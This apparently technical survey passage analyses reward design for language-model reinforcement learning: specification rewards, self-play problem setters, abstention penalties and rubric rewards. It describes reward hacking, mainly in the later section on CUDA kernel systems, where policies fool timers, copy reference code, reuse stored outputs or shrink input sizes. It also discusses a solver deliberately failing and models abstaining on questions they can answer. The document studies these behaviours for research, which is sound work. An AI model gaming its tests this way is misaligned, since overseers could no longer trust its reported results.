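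Yan and colleagues' added reward is all or nothing, and it depends on a reference that a language model wrote. If the reference is weak, a slightly stronger specification earns the full added reward. SpecRL replaces the reference with a set of wrong results. It runs the program on various inputs, then has a language model alter the outputs in ways that a weak specification might not rule out. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, Max returns 5, and the altered outputs include 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty array, the altered output is 99.

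The reward is 0.05 if the answer contains usable code, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. A specification that verifies also earns 0.50 times the share of wrong results it excludes. For these four results, the rewards are:

| Specification for Max | Verifies | Wrong results excluded | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ensures false" | no | not counted | 0.20 |
| For non-empty arrays, the result is at least every element | yes | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
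| The result is at least every element and, if the array isn't empty, is one of them | yes | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| As above, and the result is −1 for an empty array | yes | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

"Ensures true" verifies but excludes nothing, so it would earn 0.50 under this formula. If an attempt at a complete specification earns 1.00 when it verifies and 0.20 when it only compiles, then by the break-even rule it must verify more than 37.5% of the time to be worth making. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications verified only about 5% of the time on the main test set. Huang and colleagues therefore give 0 to vacuous specifications such as "ensures true" and "requires false", so that a serious attempt that compiles but does not verify earns more than an empty one that verifies.

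A nearly empty specification could still be rewarded. "The result is at least −1" is true of Max and excludes none of the four wrong results, but it would earn 0.50 if the rule applies only to the most obvious cases.

The ablation produced a failure at each end. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the table gives single-attempt results on the chained programs.

| Training | Wrong results excluded | Specifications that verify |
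|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Full reward | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| Without the reward for excluding wrong results | 19.1% | below 4.4% |
| Without the verification step | 29.4% | below 1.7% |

Without the verification step, the model learned to write over-ambitious specifications, which exclude many wrong results but which it can't prove. The reward needs the verification step to prevent this. Without the reward for excluding wrong results, the specifications were weaker, and fewer of them verified. Huang and colleagues explain that a program made of several functions verifies only if each function's specification is strong enough for the functions that call it, so a trivial specification for one function can make the whole proof fail.

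With the 7-billion-parameter model, SpecRL raised the share of wrong results excluded from 18.2% to 24.3%, while a version of Yan and colleagues' reward left it at 17.6%. This measure favors SpecRL because it trained on the same kind of test. But SpecRL also did better by the standard the other reward uses, matching or exceeding the reference specification 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.0%. Only 10.4% of SpecRL's specifications passed verification, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.1.

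Both rewards compare a specification with the existing program, not with what the programmer intended. If a bug made Max return the second-largest number, the complete specification would describe that behavior, and SpecRL would give it full reward.

### Rewards for setting problems

A model that writes problems can give another model, the solver, endless practice. The designer wants problems that the solver sometimes solves, because under GRPO a problem that it always or never solves produces no update.

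Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model as both setter and solver. As setter, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs them to find the output. As solver, it must work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the setter's reward is

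R = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero* (a different team from the one behind SpecRL), train two copies of a model, one as setter and one as solver, on mathematics questions. They have no program to compute the right answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with it, the setter's reward before any deduction for repetition is

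R = 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|

| Success rate (s or p̂) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In R-Zero the first row can't occur, because at least one of the ten answers always matches the most common one.

Zhao and colleagues say that their reward is highest for problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the most to problems that the solver hardly ever solves. Random variation between attempts moves the best target toward the middle. A problem that the solver gets right 1% of the time usually produces no success in ten attempts, and then earns nothing. If the true success rate is p, the average reward over ten attempts is

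1 − p − (1 − p)¹⁰

which peaks at about 0.70 when p is 23%. The setter therefore does best with problems somewhat harder than those R-Zero favors.

### What training the setter adds

Both teams tested how much the setter's training contributes. Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.8 on coding and mathematics benchmarks before training and 46.8 after it. When they trained it to solve problems but not to set them, it averaged 45.4. The difficulty reward thus accounts for at most 1.4 points of the 7.0-point gain. Showing the setter some of its earlier problems and asking for different ones mattered more. Without this step, the average was 43.8.

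In R-Zero, training the setter improved the solver's average mathematics score by 1.5 to 4.9 points on four models, compared with using an untrained setter. The largest gain was for Qwen3-4B-Base, whose average was 42.6 before any training, 45.0 with an untrained setter and 49.9 with a trained one.

Huang and colleagues also removed two other parts of the method. The first is a repetition penalty, which groups similar questions in a batch and reduces each question's reward by the fraction of the batch in its group. If half the questions are near copies, each of those loses 0.5. The second is a filter that passes a question to the solver only if between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match the most common answer.

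| Version (Qwen3-4B-Base) | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 45.8 | 28.7 |
| Without the filter | 47.4 | 26.7 |

In both systems, keeping the problems varied added about three points. With only a difficulty reward, a setter that has found one kind of problem with a middling success rate can keep earning reward by writing more of the same. R-Zero penalizes similar problems, but it measures similarity by shared sequences of words, so it may miss the same question in new wording.

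### Problems that are hard for the wrong reason

A problem can have a middling success rate and still be useless for training. Suppose R-Zero's setter writes the question "I am thinking of either 1 or 2. Which is it?" If the solver's answers split evenly, the question receives the full reward of 1. It also passes the filter, and the solver is then trained to give whichever answer was more common. Huang and colleagues expect the filter to remove ambiguous questions because the answers to them seldom agree. That works when the answers vary widely, but not when a question has two plausible readings.

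Huang and colleagues observed mislabeled problems when they compared the solver's most common answers with GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct, on 200 questions from each round of training. The share that matched fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Over the same rounds, the accuracy of one fixed solver fell from 59% to 47%, which they take as evidence that the questions became harder. Ambiguous or faulty questions would also lower both figures, and they don't report how many there were.

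The filter was the remedy tested. Removing it lowered the general reasoning score by 4.5 points, but the filter also discards questions that are too easy, so the loss can't be attributed to bad labels alone. Label quality still declined with the filter in place.

Absolute Zero avoids wrong labels because Python computes the answers. Its main risk is randomness, because a program that returns a random 0 or 1 would give a success rate of about 50% and a reward of 0.5, whatever the solver learned. Zhao and colleagues reject programs that fail to run or that use certain unsafe packages, and they run each program twice to check that the output is the same. A random 0-or-1 program that got past the package filter would still pass the repeat check half the time.

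A program could also be unpredictable without being random. It might apply thousands of arithmetic steps to its input and report whether the final number is even. The output would be the same on every run, so the program would pass the repeat check, but a solver that can't carry out the steps could only guess. This exploit and the random one are inferences from the reward and the checks. Zhao and colleagues report neither, and their ablations leave the checks in place.

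### One model in both roles

When the setter and solver share weights, the solver could also fail on purpose to raise the setter's reward. In Absolute Zero, the setter earns nothing for a problem that the solver always gets right, but it would earn 0.9 if the solver deliberately failed nine times in ten. A model that maximized the sum of its rewards would score lower this way, because the solver earns 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one in the proper format. Over ten attempts, honest solving gives a total of 10, and deliberate failure gives 1 − 4.5 + 0.9 = −2.6.

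The update rule also does little to reinforce deliberate failure by the solver. It applies the setter's reward only to the text of the problem, and it updates on each of the solver's answers using only that answer's own reward. A wrong answer therefore lowers the probability of similar answers, even if it raises the setter's reward. The model would have to learn to fail deliberately in some less direct way.

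Huang and colleagues tested the effect of sharing weights by training a single model in both of R-Zero's roles. The table shows the average mathematics score and the share of correct labels. They measured that share on a different sample of questions from the one above.

| Round | Two models: mathematics / correct labels | One model: mathematics / correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 / 71.0% | 47.3 / 63.4% |
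| 2 | 48.4 / 56.2% | 47.0 / 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 / 48.8% | 45.6 / 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 / 42.2% | 43.9 / 33.8% |

The single model's performance declined after the first round, while the pair's improved for three rounds. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. They don't report deliberate failure, and R-Zero creates no obvious incentive for it, since the solver is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Separate models have therefore been tested as a remedy for the instability that comes with shared weights, but not as a remedy for deliberate failure.

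Separation also only delayed the decline. Incorrect labels seem to be only part of the cause, because a 0.6-billion-parameter model started getting worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce variety and amplify a model's biases.

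### Setters for search, images and tasks without a verifier

Researchers have extended the method to other kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information, and reports that these agents match or exceed strong agents trained on curated questions and answers. For problems about images, *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, in which a model writes code to draw the picture the setter describes. The paper reports improvements across a range of benchmarks.

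*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (October 2026) builds on R-Zero but objects to its reward. The setter is supposed to produce problems that teach a solver to use tools. A success rate of 50% shows that the solver is confused, but not that a tool would help or that the solver would get better at using one. The objection also applies to Absolute Zero, which, like R-Zero, uses the solver's current success rate as a proxy for what it would learn. A designer could measure learning directly by training the solver on a problem and then testing it on others, but doing so for every problem would take a great deal of compute.

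*J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the setter and solver for tasks that have no verifier. The judge learns from pairs of responses whose order of preference is fixed in advance. This lets the system set and score open-ended problems, but its reward is only as accurate as the judge, and the setter and solver may both drift toward outputs that the judge misjudges.

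## Experiments on answering, abstaining and long-form writing

When a model answers questions or writes prose, the trivial solution is to reply "I don't know" or write a few vague sentences, and the over-ambitious one is to make more claims than the model can get right.

### When guessing pays

Most tests of factual knowledge give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that under this rule a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

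They propose penalizing wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −w. A model that is right with probability p earns p − w(1 − p) on average by answering, so by the break-even rule answering pays when

p > w/(1 + w)

| Penalty w | Answer when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They also propose stating the threshold in the question, so that one model could answer more or less cautiously as the user requires.

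### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this rule with w = 1 as a training reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. They used a model to judge whether each answer was right. For comparison, they also trained with a two-level reward, which gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Each cell below gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on CRAG.

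| Training reward | Llama, with documents | Qwen, without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 30.6 / 48.1 / 21.3 |
| Two-level | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 35.3 / 64.5 / 0.2 |
| Three-level | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 66.4 |

The two-level reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. With the three-level reward, Llama's rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower than under the two-level reward, and its rate of right answers was 3.7 points lower. Qwen, which had no documents to consult, lost more right answers but also avoided far more wrong ones.

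On MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions need several steps of reasoning, the same Qwen model abstained 91% of the time. That is close to a trivial solution, but it may also be the sensible policy. The version trained with the two-level reward answered almost every MuSiQue question and got 85% of them wrong.

The three-level policy didn't learn to abstain everywhere. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside its training, Llama abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than it solved before training. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on fixed examples that gave "I don't know" as the correct response to every question it had failed 256 times. That version abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems.

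### Heavier penalties

Wei and colleagues then changed the reward for abstaining but kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. Raising the abstention reward has the same effect on the threshold as raising w. The table shows Llama's results with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent w | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
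| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The heavier penalty made the model more cautious but didn't make it abstain on every question. Wei and colleagues prefer the middle setting because it has the largest difference between right and wrong answers, but that score assumes w = 1. If a wrong answer subtracts three times as much as a right one adds, the last model scores 3.1 and the middle one −1.6. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduces wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, especially in larger models.

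Bottman and Oblomkov (2026, *Honesty Is a Race*) did get blanket abstention with a much heavier penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, which was right on about 70% of the GSM8K training problems it answered, for 100 steps with different penalties.

| Penalty w | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
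| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.9, the model started below the required accuracy but passed it within 40 steps, so it kept answering. With a penalty of 9.4, its accuracy rose only to between 77% and 80% before it stopped answering. It even abstained on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A policy that judged each problem separately would have kept answering those problems.

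### Why the model abstains on questions it can answer

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the model using the same weights to decide whether to answer each question. If answering loses reward on average, training makes the model less likely to answer in general, including on easy questions.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In control runs that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

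A KL penalty gives little protection against blanket abstention. If a is the probability of answering, both the push from the reward and the pull back toward the reference model contain the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.01 when a is 1%, so the pull weakens as the model stops answering. The penalty for abstaining on every question is also small. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, the penalty is β·ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 when β is 0.01. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering stayed near zero for about 6,000 updates before the model began answering again.

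GRPO's division by the group's spread also changes the threshold. When seven rollouts abstain and one answers, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. The effective threshold is then 50%, even if the designer chose w = 9 to make it 90%. A heavy penalty can therefore train a model to mostly abstain, and then to answer questions that it gets right only 60% of the time.

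TruthRL avoids this distortion because with w = 1 the intended threshold is already 50%. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's documents may also have made answering worthwhile on average. The documents can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen without documents gave more wrong answers than right ones before training and still answered a third of the questions afterward.

The verifier mattered more than the penalty. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based check, the share of wrong answers fell to 3.6% and the model's score fell to −3.6, so the model gave essentially no right answers and abstained on about 96% of questions. This is probably because the rules rejected right answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a check accepts only half of the right answers, a model that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 35% of the time, and abstaining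 earns more reward than answering.

### Preventing blanket abstention

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence c. The designer applies the threshold only when people use the model. The reward is

R = 2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes an accurate report of confidence the best one. The first term is necessary because, without it, an honest model that is right 30% of the time would average 0.79, while one that deliberately answered wrongly and reported zero confidence would earn 1.

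With this reward, the small model's confidence passed the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The team read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model would learn to express its confidence accurately in words.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps abstention as an option and adjusts its advantage by 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. The advantage of abstaining rises by 0.5 if one attempt in four succeeds and falls by 0.5 if three in four succeed. The adjustment strengthens the 50% threshold but doesn't let the designer choose another. The measured benefit is small. *TIAR* beat the ordinary three-level reward on 17 of 31 test sets, about what chance would give, and each result comes from a single run.

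### Paying more for the harder answer

A designer can also encourage the ambitious answer by raising its reward. Bottman and Oblomkov asked a 3-billion-parameter code model whether short programs were correct. Answering "correct" always earned 0.3, with no check, while answering "buggy" earned more, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. Before training, 73.5% of the inputs it proposed did so. The first column below shows the average reward for reporting a bug in a buggy program, divided by the 0.3 for calling it correct.

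| Reward ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 0.95, the model learned to approve every program. At a ratio of 3, it called more than half of the correct programs buggy, although that answer never earns a reward on a correct program. Training on the buggy programs had made the model more likely to answer "buggy" for all programs, just as training on hard questions made abstention more likely in Che and colleagues' experiment. Each row after the first comes from one run.

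In a similar experiment with logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether improvement during training can make up for an answer being slightly unprofitable at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, the model finished training giving the harder answer on 68% to 85% of the problems that called for it, in all four runs. They then replaced the check with a lottery that paid equally often at the start but didn't reward improvement. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or below, so the earlier result depended on rewarding improvement.

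### Precision, detail and relevance in long answers

A long answer contains many claims, so the model also has to decide how much to say. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, varied the reward for this directly. (They are a different team from those behind SIRL, COBALT and pass@k training.) Their checking system, VeriScore, uses language models to split an answer into factual claims and compare each with web search results. If F of an answer's T claims have support, the reward is

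R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. B, which should keep the answer relevant, is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can lead to short answers, since stating one fact correctly is easier than stating fifty. This happened in their preparatory stage, which trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning started from that model. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

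| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

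The third row has the best precision but the lowest preference score. The model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version said he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues found it counterintuitive that a bonus for detail also raised precision, but the formula can explain it. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims have support, the precision term is 30/41 = 0.73, and adding a claim raises this term on average if the claim is more than 73% likely to be right. A familiar fact is likely enough to be right whether or not it is relevant, so the precision term already rewards padding.

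The detail term also rewards less certain claims. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the required probability in this example falls to about 65%. This fits the last two rows, where the larger detail bonus added 11.4 supported claims and 4.2 unsupported ones.

The relevance term reversed the fall in preference with little loss of precision. The gain is more credible because the judge, GPT-4o, is different from and stronger than the Llama model that supplied the training reward. But the precision scores come from another version of the checking system used for the reward, and no people judged the answers.

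### Rubrics that reward coverage

Many open-ended tasks use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judging model applies to each answer. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If most criteria require something to be present, a longer answer has more chances to meet them and loses no reward for its other content.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria requiring something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to meeting criteria requiring something to be absent. Factual accuracy also worsened. The added length may have contributed, since every additional claim might be wrong, but the evidence is correlational.

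*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes adding precision to the reward, defined as the share of an answer's statements that are both correct and necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so a low value of either lowers it sharply. The table shows this reward, with equal weights, for three invented answers and a rubric of five criteria.

| Answer | Coverage reward | Reward with precision |
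|---|---|---|
| Meets all five, with ten false or unnecessary statements added | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Meets four and adds nothing | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Meets one and adds nothing | 0.20 | 0.33 |

This reward discourages both padding and saying too little, but the judging model has to decide which statements are necessary.

A simple limit on length is cruder and can reduce quality. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tested a length penalty on the model's reasoning, not on its final answer. The rubric reward fell when reasoning exceeded 8,000 tokens and reached zero at 16,000. The model trained with this penalty scored 20.9 on the benchmark, compared with 24.6 without the penalty and 22.8 before reinforcement learning. Its reasoning averaged about 4,000 tokens, half the length at which the penalty began.

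Creative writing has no factual claims to count, and judging models can give longer responses higher scores even when they are no better. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared a model trained on a single numerical score with one trained by a judge that generates a written assessment. The model trained on the numerical score wrote responses that were 45% longer, with seven times as much text explaining or praising its own work. The two models used different training algorithms, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. A bonus for originality would have a similar problem, because a judge might give high scores to text that is merely strange. In factual writing, an invented claim is likely to look more original than a well-known fact.

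Testing whether a higher rubric score means a better answer requires a measure that wasn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured quality without the training judge or rubrics, and concluded from the gap between this measure and the training score that policies exploit rubric rewards. To reduce this, it randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, which makes a fixed template less useful.

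### No execution check for long answers

With code, a designer can run the program and withhold every bonus until it passes its tests. A similar gate works for questions about long documents when the answer can be checked. *LongTraceRL* (2026) compared giving a rubric bonus to every response with giving it only to correct ones. The gated version averaged 59.0 across the benchmarks and the ungated version 57.1. Without the gate, total training reward was higher even though the model gave fewer correct answers, because wrong answers also received the bonus. The policy increasingly listed names that appeared in the documents and resembled the right answer.

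An essay or a biography has no single answer to check. VeriScore can estimate how many claims have support, but it relies on a language model to interpret search results. An essay also can't be run like code to test whether it is relevant or original.

Giving a bonus for detail only when every claim is right would favor short answers, which the bonus is meant to prevent. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, an answer with 40 claims qualifies only 13% of the time, while one with three claims qualifies 86% of the time.

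## Reported cases of models exploiting these rewards

A developer's account of an exploit shows that it can happen but seldom shows how often, because developers describe the exploits they noticed and rarely count them. It also usually doesn't show which reward term was responsible, since few developers repeat the training without that term. However, these accounts do reveal flaws that nobody had thought to test for.

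The best-documented cases come from three systems that write CUDA kernels. All three used KernelBench, and several of the exploits relied on bugs in its testing program.

### Three systems and their scores

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which searched for fast kernels without training a model. Language models proposed kernels, and the system tested and scored them, then showed the better ones to the models as examples for the next round. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders failed to verify the claimed speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. By 24 February, Sakana had acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

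Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to write a kernel and then revise it over several turns. An incorrect kernel earned 0 and a correct one earned

R = 0.3 + speedup

The third system, CUDA-L1, used the speedup alone as its reward. It also put two earlier programs and their scores into each prompt, choosing high-scoring programs more often. An undetected hack could therefore spread both through weight updates and as an example to imitate in later prompts.

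### Exploiting the timer

KernelBench timed a program by placing start and end marks in the GPU's main work queue. CUDA-L1's policy wrote programs that moved work to extra queues, so the GPU could reach the end mark before the work was finished. *CUDA-L1* is unusual in reporting how many programs did this. In the first version of the system, 82 of the 250 did, and the overall speedup was measured at 18x. The fix makes the timer wait for every queue.

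Users on GitHub found a second timing exploit. The program returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when something read it. The correctness check read it after the timer had stopped, so the answer was right but the recorded time left out the calculation. The *CUDA-L1* developers now check, before stopping the timer, that the output is an ordinary array with memory allocated to it. When a reader on Hugging Face questioned the benchmarking, the developers replied that they had fixed the timing and added stronger baselines.

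One of their precautions could not have caught either exploit. If a program appeared more than 3 times as fast as the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, they timed it again on another GPU of the same type and accepted the result if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. This removes random errors, but a program that hides its work from the timer does so on every GPU, so the two measurements would still agree.

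The speed curve determines how much reward such an exploit earns. The table compares a copy of the reference, an honest kernel and a kernel with a fake speedup of 18x, assuming that no check catches the copy or the fake. The honest kernel runs 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch and beats torch.compile by more than 5%. The last row shows how often the fake must pass the tests to match the average reward of an honest kernel that always passes.

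| Program | Speedup only (CUDA-L1) | 0.3 + speedup (Kevin) | 1 + speedup, capped at 3 (Dr. Kernel without PR) | Milestones (CUDA Agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 1x | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Honest kernel, 1.5x | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fake, 18x | 18.0 | 18.3 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Success rate the fake needs | 8% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

With an uncapped reward, the fake is worth attempting even if it fails nine times in ten. The cap makes the fake much less attractive, but it still earns the most when it passes. Under the milestones, a passing fake earns no more than a passing honest kernel. But honest kernels often fail, and a timing exploit may work almost every time. If the honest kernel passes only half the time, the fake can earn more on average under all four rewards.

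CUDA-L1 also limits the reward itself, by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper limit is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, whatever speedup that corresponds to, although the paper justifies it by saying that a 1.5x speedup over PyTorch is already significant. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation as well, so a clipped hack in a group with seven other rollouts that share a lower reward still gets an advantage of 2.65. Clipping helps more when the other rollouts' rewards vary.

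### Exploiting the reference program

Baronio and colleagues often saw reward hacking in early experiments with smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters. The model copied the PyTorch reference, which earned a reward of 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 for no work. Sometimes it wrote a broken kernel that fell back to PyTorch when it failed, or made its program inherit the reference's code.

They attribute this to the gap between the model's ability and the difficulty of the tasks. When every honest attempt fails, only the hacked kernel gets a positive reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies its advantage. They sampled 16 rollouts for each task. If one is a hacked kernel and the other 15 fail, the hacked kernel's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each failure's is about −0.26. A higher reward for fast kernels wouldn't help in a group like this, which has none.

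The team switched to the more capable QwQ-32B, but on tasks that combine several operations, the model still fused the simple ones and left the convolution to PyTorch. The team then gave no reward to programs that used PyTorch's functions for the computation or contained the keywords needed for a fallback or for inheriting the reference's code. These rules take almost no computing time, but they also deny reward to legitimate programs that happen to use one of the keywords. A rule that checks only for PyTorch functions could also miss direct calls to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists such calls among the ways that models avoid writing kernels.

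A program can also gain from a badly written reference. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the revised account of Sakana's system, describes a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference carries out the full multiplication, including the zeros. Sakana's kernel only scales each row of the ordinary matrix and runs 51 times as fast.

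The other task applies a convolution, averages the result over its channels and then applies softmax, which rescales a set of numbers so that they sum to 1. After the averaging, each set contains only one number, so softmax always returns 1 and the final output is the same for every input. Sakana's kernel writes that constant and has a reported speedup of 124x. Its code still contains the convolution but never uses the result, so a compiler can remove it.

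Lange and colleagues call both kernels cheating, though each gives the right output. A good programmer would arguably write the diagonal kernel, and *CUDA-L1* presents the same improvement as a success, with a 64x speedup. The constant kernel is closer to a trivial solution, since it would be useless to anyone who wanted a fast convolution. A stricter correctness check would accept both programs, so the designer has to fix the task itself.

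Lange and colleagues list as compromised 88 of the 200 KernelBench tasks that involve single operations or short sequences of operations. Excluding these tasks lowered their system's average speedup from 3.13x to 1.49x. They attribute the higher figure largely to loopholes, but the exclusion also removed real speedups over inefficient reference code. For about 60 of the 88 tasks, the only fault listed is that a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the reference inefficient.

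The same caution applies to CUDA-L1's corrected results. The average speedup of 3.12x covers all 250 tasks, including the compromised ones. The median is 1.42x, so a minority of very large speedups accounts for much of the average.

### Exploiting the test inputs

Each KernelBench task fixes quantities such as the number of examples to process at once. *CUDA-L1* reports that its policy learned to write programs that ran faster because they reduced these numbers and so had less to compute. The developers now instruct the model in its prompt to keep the numbers unchanged.

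A kernel's speed advantage can also depend on the input sizes used in testing, even when the kernel breaks no rule. Lange and colleagues took kernels that their system had tuned for one input size and timed them on others. The kernels for layer normalization and for a small neural-network layer lost some of their advantage, while one for a larger block of an image-recognition network kept it. A reward based on timings at only one size gives full credit to all of them. Baronio and colleagues acknowledge that their measured speedups hold only for the sizes they tested.

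When inputs are very small, starting a kernel can take longer than the computation itself, so the reward mostly measures startup time. Baronio and colleagues enlarged the inputs of the affected tasks. For their new test tasks, they required the reference implementation to run for more than 0.1 milliseconds.

### Exploiting stored results

KernelBench ran the reference implementation immediately before the new kernel, so the kernel's output could be assigned the same memory, which still held the correct answer. Baronio and colleagues found that a kernel could compute only part of the output and still pass. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes the extreme case, a kernel that passes without computing anything.

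This exploit completely defeats a correctness gate. A kernel that computes a tenth of the output might take a tenth of the time, and a reward of 0.3 plus speedup would then give it 10.3, as if it were correct. Baronio and colleagues fixed the bug by running the new kernel first, before there is a correct answer for it to find.

CUDA-L1's policy wrote programs that saved each output under the memory address of its input and returned the saved output whenever an input appeared at the same address. When the test repeats an input, the program skips nearly all the computation. If a new input occupies the old address, the saved output is wrong, but it can still pass if it differs from the correct one by less than the test's tolerance.

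A wrong stored answer is most likely to pass on tasks whose outputs hardly change. Lange and colleagues excluded tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01 or vary by less than 0.01 when the inputs change. CUDA-L1 instead increased the number of random test inputs from 5 to 1,000. This makes a wrong stored answer less likely to pass every time, but it doesn't help on tasks where every answer is nearly the same.

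### When a gain outweighs a penalty

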